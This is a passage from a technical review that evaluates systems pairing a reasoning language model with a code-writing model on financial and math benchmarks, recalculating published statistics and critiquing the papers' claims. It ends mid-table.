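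All these differences are small for a set of 238 problems. The 95% confidence interval for the pair's score runs from about 83% to 91%, which includes every score in the table except o1's in text. A problem-by-problem comparison would be more informative, since all the systems answered the same questions, but Tang and colleagues do not publish one.

Suppose the pair solved six problems that R1's own programs missed and missed none that those programs solved. Two equally good systems would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time. If the pair gained seven problems and lost one, for the same net gain of six, the figure would be 7%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The second model's contribution is therefore significant only if the pair lost no problems. The 11-problem gain over R1 in text is more secure and would remain significant even if the pair had gained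 18 problems and lost seven.

The same caution applies to o1's three-problem lead over the pair, which can't be significant on any split. But o1 achieved its score without a second model, so the experiment is no reason to prefer two models to one stronger model. Tang and colleagues did not report results for a pair that included o1.

The pair is also likely to be expensive. On the Hard set, R1 generated 742,000 tokens in text, or about 3,100 per problem, and Claude generated 110,000 when it wrote programs by itself. Together they would use roughly 850,000 tokens, compared with 505,000 for o1 and 54,000 for GPT-4o when each wrote its own programs. (The appendix's column headings for these figures appear to be reversed, since o1's only entry for programs is under Easy, but it wrote programs only for the Hard set.) By this estimate, the pair uses about 16 times as many tokens as GPT-4o to solve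 ten more problems. Prices per token differ between models, so the cost ratio would differ.

### What went wrong in 80 failures

To find out why R1 failed, Tang and colleagues sorted 80 of its wrong answers into four categories.

| Subset | Misunderstood problem | Wrong formula | Wrong input | Calculation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| Medium | 5 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
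| Hard | 8 | 14 | 3 | 15 | 40 |

They describe these as failures of program of thoughts, but the sampled answers, at least for the Hard problems, are probably text answers. The sample has 40 Hard problems, and R1's programs failed on only 35. R1 failed on exactly 40 in text, and all four printed examples are worked out in text. Calculation errors in 37.5% to 45% of cases would also be surprising for program of thoughts.

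The category also covers more than arithmetic. Tang and colleagues define it as a loss of precision from rounding or from invented numbers, but they also mention unit conversions, percentage formats, significant digits and signs. An interpreter does not prevent most of these errors. For example, one FinanceMath problem asks for a fund's return over three years as a percentage, and the answer is 0.548. A program that omits the multiplication by 100 prints 0.00548 and is marked wrong, even though every operation it performs is correct.

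Results on the Easy problems suggest that such errors make up much of the category. R1 failed on 102 of these problems when answering in text. If 45% of those failures were calculation errors, as in the sample, R1 miscalculated about 46 of the 1,000 Easy problems, which is a lot for problems that average fewer than two operations. R1's own programs did no better, scoring 89.2% compared with 89.8% in text, so running code evidently did not remove these errors. The 45% is very uncertain, though, because only 20 failures were sampled.

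The printed example of a calculation error is genuine. R1 had to price a put option, which is the right to sell a share at a fixed price. It used the right formula but answered $5.44 instead of $5.46, an error of almost 0.4%. Tang and colleagues attribute this to excessive rounding. R1 did write 0.06908 for a logarithm that is 0.06899, but this hardly matters, because R1's later intermediate values would still give $5.46 with exact probabilities from the normal distribution. R1 must have made the two-cent error in the probabilities themselves, which a program would get from a library function. An error of 0.00015 in them is enough to change the price by that much.

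Code would not have helped with the examples from the other categories. In one, R1 valued a two-year bond but added a risk premium of 0.4 percentage points to the interest rate in both years, when it applied only to the second. It answered 851.299 instead of 854.466. R1 also made a small mistake in the last division, but a program following the same steps would print 851.313, still outside the margin. In another example, R1 calculated the return on a soybean futures contract and left out the loss from replacing the expiring contract with a more expensive one. It answered 1.537% instead of 0.853%.

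The example of a wrong input is less convincing. An employee buys 200 shares through a company plan that offers a 15% discount, "at a purchase price of $40 per share", and sells them at $55. R1 took $40 as the price the employee paid and calculated a gain of $3,000. The answer key applies the discount to the $40 and gives $4,200. R1's reading seems at least as natural. If even a few of the 238 Hard problems have similarly disputable answers, they could account for a difference of three or six problems between systems.

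### Eleven of twelve calculation errors

Tang and colleagues state that the pair of R1 and Claude corrected 91.7% of the numerical calculation errors. They don't give the count, but it was very probably 11 of 12. No other fraction with a denominator below 24 gives the same percentage, and the pair solved 11 more problems than R1 did in text.

However, the sample of failures has 15 calculation errors on Hard problems, and no whole number out of 15 gives a correction rate of 91.7%. The researchers note that some failures combined several kinds of error, so they may have left out three mixed cases, but they don't explain the difference. The correction rate would be 73% if measured against all 15 errors.

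Either way, the percentage compares the pair with R1's text answers, so it includes errors that R1 could have avoided by running its own code and does not measure what Claude added.

If the 40 sampled Hard failures are R1's text failures, the table also gives a rough limit on how much better calculation could help. Correcting all 15 calculation errors would bring R1 to 213 problems, or 89.5%, one more than o1 solved. The other 25 failures are plan errors, which the code model could fix only by departing from R1's plan.

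Tang and colleagues also tried to improve the plans directly. For each question, a search system retrieved up to three functions from their library and added them to the prompt. In the best version, GPT-4o wrote the search queries and judged which functions were useful. R1, reasoning in text without running any code, rose from 198 to 207 correct answers, only two fewer than the pair. GPT-4o, which wrote programs, rose from 198 to 218, or 91.6%, the best result on the Hard set. GPT-4o's starting score is one problem lower here than in the main results. Adding ten passages from the original articles instead made both models slightly worse.

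The comparison overstates the benefit of retrieval because the researchers wrote the new questions using functions from the same library. The search could therefore find the exact formula behind a question, along with the answer key's interpretation of any ambiguous wording. A company that looks up formulas in its own manuals would probably benefit less.

### Which models gain from writing programs

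Tang and colleagues tested 13 models in text and with programs. The table gives the scores in percent for seven of them.

| Model | Easy, text | Easy, program | Medium, text | Medium, program | Hard, text | Hard, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 79.2 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 88.1 | 84.6 | 87.9 | 65.6 | 83.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.7 | 88.4 | 85.7 | 88.2 | 68.5 | 83.6 |
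| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 85.2 | 87.3 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| o3-mini | 88.8 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 88.6 | 77.3 | 84.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 83.5 | 74.9 | 81.1 | 72.8 | 63.5 | 61.8 |

On the Hard set, Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, gained the most from programs, 21 points, and GPT-4o gained 18. Most of the models that reason at length before answering gained less, probably because they calculate more carefully in text. On the Easy set, programs made little difference to any of these models except QwQ-32B-Preview.

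GPT-4o's scores give a rough estimate of how often it miscalculated. If it planned equally well in text and in code, at least a fifth of its correct plans on the Hard set led to a wrong number when it worked in text. For a problem with ten operations, that corresponds to a success rate of about 0.976 per operation. But some of the gain from writing programs may have come from better plans, as seems to have happened with Codex, in which case GPT-4o's arithmetic was more accurate than this estimate.

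When it wrote programs, QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental reasoning model from Alibaba, lost less than 2 points of accuracy on the Hard set and more than 8 on each of the other two. One would expect this from a weak programmer, since faulty code lowers accuracy on every set, but on Hard problems the interpreter makes up for most of the loss by preventing calculation errors. A separate code model might have helped QwQ-32B-Preview much more than it helped R1, but Tang and colleagues used only R1 as a reasoner.

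R1's results outside the Hard set are a reason not to use programs for every problem. Over all 2,238 problems, it solved about 2,007 in text and 1,993 with programs. The published averages, 88.0% and 88.1%, don't show this difference because they give the 238 Hard problems the same weight as each set of 1,000. Tang and colleagues report the pair's score only for the Hard set, where R1 had most to gain from running code. On the Medium and Easy sets, Claude's own programs scored below R1's text answers, so the pair might do no better than R1's text answers there, or even worse.

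### Newer models

R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are old models by late 2026 standards, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer ones. The research firm AIMultiple has rerun the 238 Hard problems on single models. In the September 2025 edition, Şimşek tested 30 models and recommended GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini for the highest accuracy. In the late 2026 edition, *Benchmark of 90+ LLMs in Finance*, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max solved 210 problems (88.24%) and the cheaper Qwen3.8-Flash solved 208 (87.39%). Qwen3.8-Flash's whole run cost 84 cents, and its score was within one problem of R1 and Claude working together.

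*FinMathBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives a better idea of whether strong models still gain from code. It has 946 financial questions in Chinese, built from a bank of 148 formulas. A question can combine up to four formulas, so that the answer to one part becomes an input to another. The study compares text with programs, as Tang and colleagues did, but tests only single models.

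| Model | Text, all questions | Program, all questions | Program, one formula | Program, four formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 83.4% | 89.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 74.8% | 82.7% | 89.6% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.6% | 77.7% | 92.5% | 38.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 78.4% | 90.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o | 57.8% | 62.8% | 81.8% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.9% | 61.3% | 83.0% | 15.8% |

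R1 gained 14 points from writing programs here, compared with 2 on the Hard set of FinanceReasoning. QwQ-32B gained 22, so it does not share the preview version's trouble with programs. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the comparison, gained almost 5. How much running code helps depends on the benchmark as well as the model.

R1's programs also did much better than those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two models that turned its plans into code in 2025. These scores combine planning with coding, so Claude could still be better at coding a finished plan. But they make it less plausible that R1 needed a partner because it could not write code.

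Every model's programs did far worse on four-formula problems than on one-formula problems. Nearly all of the drop must come from errors in planning or translation, since the interpreter does the arithmetic. He and colleagues report that models often "correct" an extreme but valid value in the question to something more typical. This is a particular risk for a two-model system, because if the reasoner changes a value and the code model takes its inputs from the reasoning path, the program will calculate precisely with the wrong number. The code model should therefore take its inputs from the original question.

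*FinMMR* (2025), a later paper from the laboratory that produced FinanceReasoning, divides the work at a different point. Its problems include tables as images, so GPT-4o turned each image into structured text and R1 did the reasoning. Together they answered 86.72% of 1,160 questions correctly, compared with 83.53% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which handled both the images and the reasoning. R1 needed a second model here because it can't read images, whereas on FinanceReasoning it could already write programs by itself.

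## Small models trained as separate planners and coders

DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not trained to work as a pair, and *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also combines ready-made models to solve programming problems. Small open models plan and code less reliably, so they might gain more from dividing the work, and researchers can retrain them for their roles. Three systems from 2024 and 2025, Husky, Brain and MSARL, take this approach with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

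The basic method is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of one task. The planner learns from questions paired with plans, and the coder learns from plans paired with programs. The fairest baseline is a single model that learns both tasks from the same examples, but few of these experiments include one.

### Husky plans one step at a time

*Husky* (Kim, Paranjape and colleagues, 2024) describes a system whose planner, the action generator, plans one step at a time. It reads the question and the work so far, writes the next step and picks a helper to carry it out. The helper can be a code generator, a math model that works in text, a model that writes web searches or a general model for common-sense questions. The result goes back to the action generator, which writes another step or gives the final answer. This loop runs for up to ten rounds.

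In one example, the question is how much larger Texas is than Washington on a map where one square inch stands for 100 square miles. The action generator first requests a search for the area of Texas (268,597 square miles), then one for Washington (71,362). It passes the subtraction and division to the code generator. The interpreter returns 1972, the general model turns that into a sentence, and the action generator reads off the answer.

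This arrangement handles plans that depend on an intermediate value. In the earlier example of a levy on profits above $9.94 million, Husky's planner could wait for the interpreter to calculate the profit before deciding whether the levy applies. But a language model rewrites every program's output as a sentence and could miscopy the number each time.

No training data existed in this format, so Kim and colleagues prompted a teacher model to write 51,461 solutions that called the helpers. They kept the 35,137 solutions that ended in the right answer and split them into about 111,000 training examples for the action generator, 44,000 programs for the code generator and 30,000 text solutions for the math model. The action generator started from Meta's Llama 2 or Llama 3, and the code and math models started from DeepSeek models already specialized in those subjects.

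Husky, with a 7-billion-parameter action generator, solved 77.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 54.9% for Lumos, an earlier system with its own fine-tuned planner. Kim and colleagues sent Lumos's requests to Husky's helpers, so most of this 23-point gap should come from better planning.

However, DeepSeekMath, the math model that Husky started from, did better on GSM8K by itself. The table compares DeepSeekMath's accuracy when reasoning in text with that of the 7-billion-parameter version of Husky. MATH is a set of high-school competition problems, and the other rows are topics from two other collections.

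| Test | DeepSeekMath alone, in text | Husky |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.2% | 77.9% |
| MATH | 42.1% | 40.9% |
| Multiplication and division | 64.1% | 86.8% |
| Basic mathematics | 44.3% | 62.0% |
| Calculus | 28.3% | 44.6% |
| Number theory | 44.4% | 53.9% |
| Physics | 51.2% | 45.9% |
| Geometry | 57.3% | 46.2% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that DeepSeekMath did well on GSM8K and MATH because its training data included problems from both. They add that stepwise execution helped on eight of the ten topics in the other two collections. That count is correct for the Llama 3 version of Husky, but the version in the table was ahead on only six.

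Husky gained most where exact calculation or symbolic algebra matters, and it lost on physics and geometry. We would expect this if most of the benefit came from the interpreter, but the comparison can't confirm it because DeepSeekMath had no interpreter in this test. A single model that wrote its own programs might have gained as much.

On GSM8K, Husky doesn't really separate reasoning from computation either, because it gives much of the work to a math model that calculates in text. When Kim and colleagues replaced DeepSeekMath as the math model with Tulu 2, a general model of the same size, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 49.3%.

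Husky also compared three models as the code generator. On TabMWP, a set of word problems with tables, it scored 77.6% with DeepSeek's coding model, 74.5% with Llama 3 and 42.6% with CodeTulu, an older coding model. On FinQA, the three versions scored 20.8%, 20.7% and 6.9%. A weak coder therefore lowered the scores considerably, but a specialized coding model was hardly better than a good general model with the same fine-tuning.

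In another version, every trained model in the system started from Llama 3. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.9% to 70.6%, but accuracy on FinQA rose from 20.9% to 23.2%, so starting from specialist models didn't help on these financial questions. FinQA scores are low throughout this study, probably because answers had to match exactly. GPT-4 got 33.0% in text here, compared with 58.2% in the program-of-thoughts experiments.

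### Separate training from the start can hurt

Husky's models were trained separately from the start. *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach with two alternatives, on tasks that involve calling online services rather than doing arithmetic. A planner decides what to do next, a caller writes the request to the service, and a summarizer writes the answer for the user. The table shows results for Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, on services the models had seen in training.

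| Training | Right kind of next step | Request names the right action | Invented service names |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model does everything | 81.9% | 53.3% | 2.3% |
| Three models, separate from the start | 87.5% | 45.1% | 7.7% |
| One model learns everything, then three copies specialize | 88.9% | 58.9% | 0.6% |

Separate training raised *p* in the earlier formula, the planner's chance of producing a right plan, but lowered *t*, the caller's chance of turning that plan into something that works. The caller had only practised writing requests, so it had probably learned less about what they are for. Training one model on the whole task before specializing it avoided this decline. The pattern was the same with 13-billion-parameter models.

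Shen and colleagues compared each step with a reference solution, so these figures don't measure how often the agents completed a task. The three specialists also have three times as many parameters in total as the single model. Still, the comparison between the two three-model systems is informative, and neither Husky nor Brain includes one like it.

### Brain trains one Code Llama to plan and another to code

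*Brain-Inspired Two-Stage Approach* (Chen, Chen and Zhou, 2024) is closer to the financial experiment's reasoner and code model. It names its two models after the brain's frontal and parietal lobes, but both are Code Llama 7B, Meta's model for writing code, fine-tuned differently. The planner writes the whole plan before the coder starts.

They built the training data backwards, from working programs to plans:

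1. Four existing models from a family called ToRA, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, solved each of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training questions 100 times. Of the 3 million solutions, 90,000 were correct and different from one another.
2. GPT-3.5 read questions with their programs and wrote the plan behind each program.
3. One Code Llama learned to write plans from questions, using 55,000 examples.
4. The other learned to write programs from questions and plans, using 90,000 examples.

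One example given to GPT-3.5 concerns a building with 15 floors and 8 units per floor, where three quarters of the units are occupied. The plan is to multiply the units per floor by the number of floors, multiply that total by the occupied fraction, and subtract the result from the total. Running the program gives 30 empty units. Plans in this style contain no calculated figures, so the system doesn't have to disregard any.

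The planner then went through preference training, which, unlike fine-tuning, uses worse plans as well as the ones the researchers want the model to imitate. GPT-3.5 scored the planner's plans for 2,500 questions that the researchers had held back from fine-tuning. Each plan could get up to three points, for fitting the question, avoiding repetition and including every key step.

The scoring instructions include an example of a bad plan. The problem is to find Josh's profit after he buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs that increase its value by 150%. The plan subtracts the repair cost from the purchase price, takes 150% of the result and subtracts the repair cost again, so a program that followed it would report a loss of $5,000. The correct answer is a profit of $70,000, because the house is worth $200,000 after the repairs. The plan receives half a point in the example.

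Chen, Chen and Zhou used a method called direct preference optimization. It takes a question with a better plan *a* and a worse plan *b*, and compares the planner's current probabilities, *P*, with those of a frozen copy from before this stage, *P*₀. Training increases

log(*P*(*a*) / *P*₀(*a*)) − log(*P*(*b*) / *P*₀(*b*)).

The expression grows when the planner becomes more likely than before to write the better plan, or less likely to write the worse one. The loss function flattens as the expression grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the planner does not yet distinguish well.

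### A better planner helps more than a better coder

The table gives Brain's results on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, with scores converted to numbers of problems.

| Planner | Coder | Accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one Code Llama 7B, one stage) | – | 69.0% | 910 |
| Code Llama 7B | Code Llama 7B | 71.9% | 948 |
| Code Llama 7B with preference training | Code Llama 7B | 72.9% | 962 |
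| Code Llama 7B, best version | Code Llama 7B | 74.0% | 976 |
| GPT-3.5 | Code Llama 7B | 80.4% | 1,060 |
| None (GPT-3.5, one stage) | – | 80.8% | 1,066 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 81.8% | 1,079 |

Splitting the work between two small models added 2.9 points, or 38 problems. By the usual test, this gain is statistically significant if there were no more than about 375 problems that one system solved and the other did not, which is plausible. But that test accounts only for chance in which problems are in the set. Training the same model twice also gives different scores, and Chen, Chen and Zhou report a single run.

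The researchers also used GSM8K's test set to decide when to stop training, repeating rounds for both the planner and the coder until the test score no longer improved. Even if several rounds were equally good, picking the one with the highest score could add most of a point by chance. It is unclear whether the one-stage model was trained for as many rounds or on the same examples.

ToRA-Code 7B, a published single model that also starts from Code Llama 7B, is a tougher baseline. It scores 72.6%, slightly more than the pair before preference training. Brain's best version beats it by 1.4 points, or about 18 problems, but that version uses two models and was trained partly on solutions from ToRA models up to ten times as large.

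When GPT-3.5 replaced the best small planner, accuracy rose by 6.4 points. Replacing the small coder with GPT-3.5 as well added only 1.4 points. On grade-school problems, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter coder was nearly as good as GPT-3.5 at turning a plan into a program, so most of the remaining errors were probably in the plans.

A check of ten examples supports the same conclusion. The small coder's program followed the plan in nine of them. All three wrong answers came from faulty plans, two of which the coder followed. Chen, Chen and Zhou also observe that models sometimes ignore a poor plan and write their own program, so a coder can occasionally compensate for a bad planner.

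The results are less encouraging for someone who already has GPT-3.5. It scored 80.8% by itself, and slightly less, 80.4%, when it gave its plans to the small coder. When GPT-3.5 wrote a plan first and then the program, it scored 81.8%, a gain of 13 problems over the 80.8%. That gain would be statistically significant only if the two methods' results differed on fewer than about 45 problems.

Even the 80.4% may be too high, because GPT-3.5 may have been given the solutions to the test questions when it wrote plans for them. The researchers used a prompt that tells it to write a plan based on a solution, and the prompt's example includes both a question and its worked solution. They don't say whether they also supplied solutions for the test questions.

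The variety of the training plans seems to have mattered at least as much as preference training, which added one point. The pair scored 73.8% when trained on plans drawn from many different programs for each question, and 70.1% when the plans came from only the most common program. Filtering out wrong examples changed the score by less than a point.

### MSARL and the claim that writing code disturbs reasoning

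A planner might also do better because it doesn't have to write code. In *Reducing Cognitive Load in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mathematical Problem Solving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that a model cannot easily keep track of a long solution while writing exact code. They call the resulting loss of quality cognitive load interference. If they are right, *p* falls when one model does both jobs, and a second model can restore it.

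Their pilot test used a small Qwen2.5 model from Alibaba on GSM8K's test questions. (The description of the setup gives its size as 3 billion parameters, but the results give 7 billion.) For each question, the model wrote five solutions in text alone and five that mixed text with Python. DeepSeek-R1 counted how many in each set of five had a sound approach, ignoring small calculation errors.

The model produced fewer sound solutions when it wrote code, with an average drop of 0.15 on the hardest questions and 0.06 on the easiest. If these are averages out of five solutions, as the description suggests, the drop is only 1 to 3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues call the difference significant but report no statistical test.

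A later version of the paper repeats the pilot on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, with R1 again as judge. Qwen3-4B, a newer small model, was an exception to the pattern in that test.

The choice of judge limits what the pilot can show. R1 ignored calculation errors, which running code prevents, so the test measures the drawbacks of writing code but not this benefit. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that adding code execution brings no net benefit. R1 also returned only a count for each group of five solutions, without reasons, so readers can't tell whether it judged solutions containing code by the same standard as those without.

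The later version illustrates the effect with a matrix problem:

**A** = (3, 7; −1, −2); find **A**²⁷ + **A**³¹ + **A**⁴⁰.

Since **A**³ equals −**I**, where **I** is the identity matrix, the three powers are −**I**, **A** and −**A**, and they sum to −**I**. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct found this pattern when it worked in text. When it used code, it tried to diagonalize the matrix with SymPy, got an error and then made up a false rule for the powers.

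The error was probably not real. SymPy's diagonalization function accepts complex eigenvalues unless the programmer forbids them, and this matrix has two different ones, so the printed program should run. The model may have made up the error message instead of waiting for the interpreter's output. In that case, the fault was in the connection between the model and the interpreter, and adding a second model would not necessarily fix it. The program was also needlessly complicated, because SymPy can raise the matrix to each power directly.

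*Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, a 2026 paper, describes a related problem in which a model often explains an algorithm in text and then repeats it in code. Its solution is to use a single model, rather than two, that does nearly all its reasoning in code.

### Two versions of MSARL

The first version of Wang and colleagues' system matches their hypothesis. A reasoning agent writes a step in words, a code agent writes the program for it, and the interpreter's result goes back to the reasoning agent. To add up the first ten primes, for example, the reasoning agent first writes a step to list them. Once the list comes back, it writes a step to sum them, and the result is 129.

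Wang and colleagues planned to train both agents by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The code agent would get 1 point for a program whose output matched a known intermediate result and 0.1 for one that merely ran, and lose 0.2 for an error. The reasoner's reward would depend mainly on the final answer. The experiments were unfinished when the paper came out. They say that a pair trained only by imitation beat a single model, but they give no scores.

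The later version has complete results but divides the work differently. The reasoner, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, writes the code, and the helper, a general Qwen2.5 model of the same size, only explains the interpreter's output. The system allows one program per problem. In the printed example, the reasoner works out in text that a sum of three fractions is 14/3 before any code runs, and the program then confirms it. Since the reasoner still has to write code, this version doesn't test whether giving that job to another model helps.

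The printed training algorithm also has a flaw. The helper writes three explanations for each of the reasoner's solutions, and the reasoner completes the solution from each one. The algorithm takes the rewards for the three attempts, subtracts their average from each, and divides by their spread. The helper learns from the three results, and the reasoner learns from their average. Deviations from an average always add up to zero (for rewards of 1, 1 and 0, they are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3), so the reasoner's learning signal is always zero unless the actual software differs from the printed algorithm.

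### The published averages reverse the ranking

The main results table in the later version lists an average of 55.9% for the trained pair over five sets of competition problems, 5.9 points above the best single model. The listed averages do not match the scores beside them, so the last column below gives the mean of each row.

| System (1.5 billion parameters per model) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Olympiad | AMC 2023 | Published average | Recalculated mean |
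|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, text only | 10.0 | 10.0 | 66.0 | 31.0 | 62.5 | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| One model with code | 23.3 | 20.0 | 75.6 | 48.5 | 62.5 | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| Pair without joint training | 23.3 | 20.0 | 74.4 | 47.0 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 45.4 |
| Pair with joint training | 16.7 | 16.7 | 77.6 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 55.9 | 43.5 |

Of the three systems that use code, the single model ranks first by recalculated mean and the trained pair ranks last. In Wang and colleagues' table, the untrained pair doesn't beat the best single model on any of the five sets, although they write that it surpasses that model and cite this as evidence that decoupling works in its own right.

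The reversed ranking is also weak evidence against the pair. AIME 2024 and 2025 have 30 problems each and AMC 2023 has 40, so the trained pair solved five fewer problems than the single model across those three sets. It solved ten more on MATH-500. When each system answered eight times and the most common answer counted, the pair averaged 50.6% and the single model 49.2%. These differences are too small to establish that either system is better.

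Comparing text with code within a single model is more informative. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 10 points on average when it could write and run programs, so any interference with its reasoning was smaller than the benefit of the interpreter. The 7-billion-parameter model's mean score in the same study fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.4%, with gains on two test sets and losses on three.

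### Training a planner for a particular partner

In Brain's preference training, GPT-3.5 judged how good a plan looked, and nobody checked whether the coder could use it. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) address this in *Correct Is Not Enough*. They train only the planner and leave its partner, the executor, unchanged. The planner's reward is

½*V* + ½*s*·*u*.

Here *V* measures whether the executor's final result is correct. A separate model gives the plan a quality score *s* between 0 and 1, and *u* is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without one. The second term is zero if the plan doesn't change the executor's success rate, even if the plan is well written. If a plan scores 0.9 and raises the success rate from one try in three to two in three, the term is worth 0.15.

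On programming problems, this reward raised the average for Qwen2.5-7B from 50.5% to 54.9%. Rewarding only correct results gave 52.3%, and adding the quality score without *u* gave 51.6%. So the executor could not always use plans that read well. Han and colleagues also tried an ordinary Qwen model as the quality judge, and it gave full marks to 573 of 600 plans. If GPT-3.5 also gave nearly all of Brain's plans high scores, that could help explain why preference training added so little.

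In the math tests, the executor writes the answer in text with no interpreter, so any gain must come from the planning. The average for the Qwen2.5-7B pair rose from 46.5% to 69.2%, but the trained planner reached 70.2% when it solved the problems alone. In the two other model families, the pair scored higher than the planner alone, by 1 point and 0.1 points. Training the planner helped, but having another model finish the work made almost no difference.

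Reinforcement learning can also train every member of a team. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and reported average gains of 9.0 to 17.9% in mathematics. They found that whether all the roles should share one model or each have its own depends on the task.

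## Mixing planners and coders from different model families

The work on Brain and on pairing DeepSeek-R1 with Claude covered no more than a few combinations of models, so it doesn't show whether one model's plan is useful to coders in general. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, a November 2026 study led from Peking University, pairs many planners with many coders on programming problems. Every system, with or without a plan, writes a program that the researchers run. They all get the same benefit from running code, so any difference in results comes from the plan or the coder.

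Plans worked about as well for other models as for the model that wrote them. But many planner-coder pairs did worse than the coder without a plan, and only strong planners helped reliably.

### How a plan passes from planner to coder

Let *x* be the problem, *z* the plan and *c* the code. The planner *P* and the coder *C* then work in two steps:

*z* ~ *P*(*z* | *x*), *c* ~ *C*(*c* | *x*, *z*).

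The coder receives both the problem and the plan, so it can in principle detect a mistake in the plan. Direct generation leaves out *z*.

All planners got the same prompt, with instructions to write a "concise, implementation-ready plan that another programmer can follow". The plan must be a short numbered list that gives the data structures, control flow and main operations in order, and must preserve edge cases and the output format. It must not contain code, pseudocode, alternative solutions, deliberation or self-correction.

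Each planner wrote three plans per problem, with some randomness. The researchers gave all three, good or bad, to every coder. Coders always chose the most probable next token. A planner-coder pair's score is its average Pass@1 over the three plans. Some models have an optional thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and the researchers switched it off for both planning and coding.

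The first benchmark, LiveCodeBench, supplied 175 Python problems from early 2025 that each require a complete program. The second, Code2Bench, supplied 217 tasks that each require a single function. It compares each function's output with that of a reference solution on many generated inputs.

### A model's own plan has no special advantage

The researchers sorted 13 models into five groups. Four groups contain open models of similar size from Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Mistral's Ministral-3 families. The fifth contains DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Within each group, every model planned for every other model, giving 44 cross-model pairs across the two benchmarks. In 27 of these pairs, the coder did at least as well with the other model's plans as with its own.

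Of the 44 cross-model pairs, 27 (61%) did better than the same coder working from its own plan, but this doesn't mean that mixing models is better. If one of two models writes better plans for both coders, swapping plans helps the weaker planner and hurts the stronger one, so exactly half of the cross-model pairs do better. If models worked best from their own plans, the count would be below 22, so a count of 27 is evidence that they don't.

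The ranking of planners was also stable. In nine of the ten comparisons (five groups on two benchmarks), the same planner was best for every coder. In the tenth, one coder did better with a different planner, but by only 0.31 points. Part of this stability comes from the design, because a lucky set of three plans helps every coder that uses it. But luck can't explain why Qwen3 was the best planner in all three of the smaller size groups on both benchmarks.

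A good planner is not always a good coder. Qwen3-8B solved fewer problems directly than Ministral-3-8B, but it wrote better plans. One LiveCodeBench problem concerns the smallest and largest members of every subsequence with at most *k* elements. Listing all subsequences takes too long. Qwen3-8B planned instead to sort the numbers and count how often each is the smallest or largest. For example, for the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with *k* = 2, the largest member is 3 in three subsequences, 2 in two subsequences and 1 in one.

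Both models failed this problem when they coded directly. Qwen3-8B also made a translation error when it coded from its own plan, and Ministral-3-8B's own plan used a different method that didn't work. Only Qwen3-8B's plan with Ministral-3-8B's code solved it.

Two studies of longer reasoning texts found that reasoning transferred better between models of the same family. In *CoT-X* (2025), which passed reasoning between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models of various sizes, transfer worked best within a family. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) reports the same tendency, although the small Qwen3-0.6B still improved when it continued partial reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A full reasoning text probably contains more patterns specific to a model family than a short numbered plan with the deliberation removed.

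### Many plans are worse than no plan

A coder with its own plan is an easy baseline to beat, because planning first often lowered a model's score. Models that planned for themselves beat their own direct-generation scores in only 9 of 26 results. Across all pairs in the five groups, 25 of 70 beat the coder working alone. Even the best 8B pair on LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B planning for Ministral-3-8B, scored 28.95%, below the 29.14% that Ministral-3-8B scored without a plan.

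Many of these differences are tiny. One LiveCodeBench problem is worth 0.57 points, and the direct scores come from a single run. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 114 problems solved (65.14%) to 99 (56.57%) with its own plans. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 102 (58.29%) to 89 (50.86%) with plans from Qwen3.5-27B, an older and weaker model of the same size.

The planning prompt may have caused some of the loss. It forbids deliberation, and the researchers capped plans at 2,048 tokens. A model that codes directly has 8,192 tokens and can work through the problem in text before it writes the program. For a model such as V4.1-Flash, planning first may have replaced longer reasoning with shorter reasoning.

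Plans from stronger models gave much better results. The researchers had Qwen3.5-27B and the three advanced models plan for 12 coders with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The coder beat its direct score in 93 of 96 cases, and all three exceptions involved Qwen3.8-27B, the best of the 12 at coding alone. The table shows how GPT-5.6-Sol's plans affected some of these coders and two of the advanced models, in percent.

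| Coder | LiveCodeBench, direct | LiveCodeBench, with plans | Code2Bench, direct | Code2Bench, with plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
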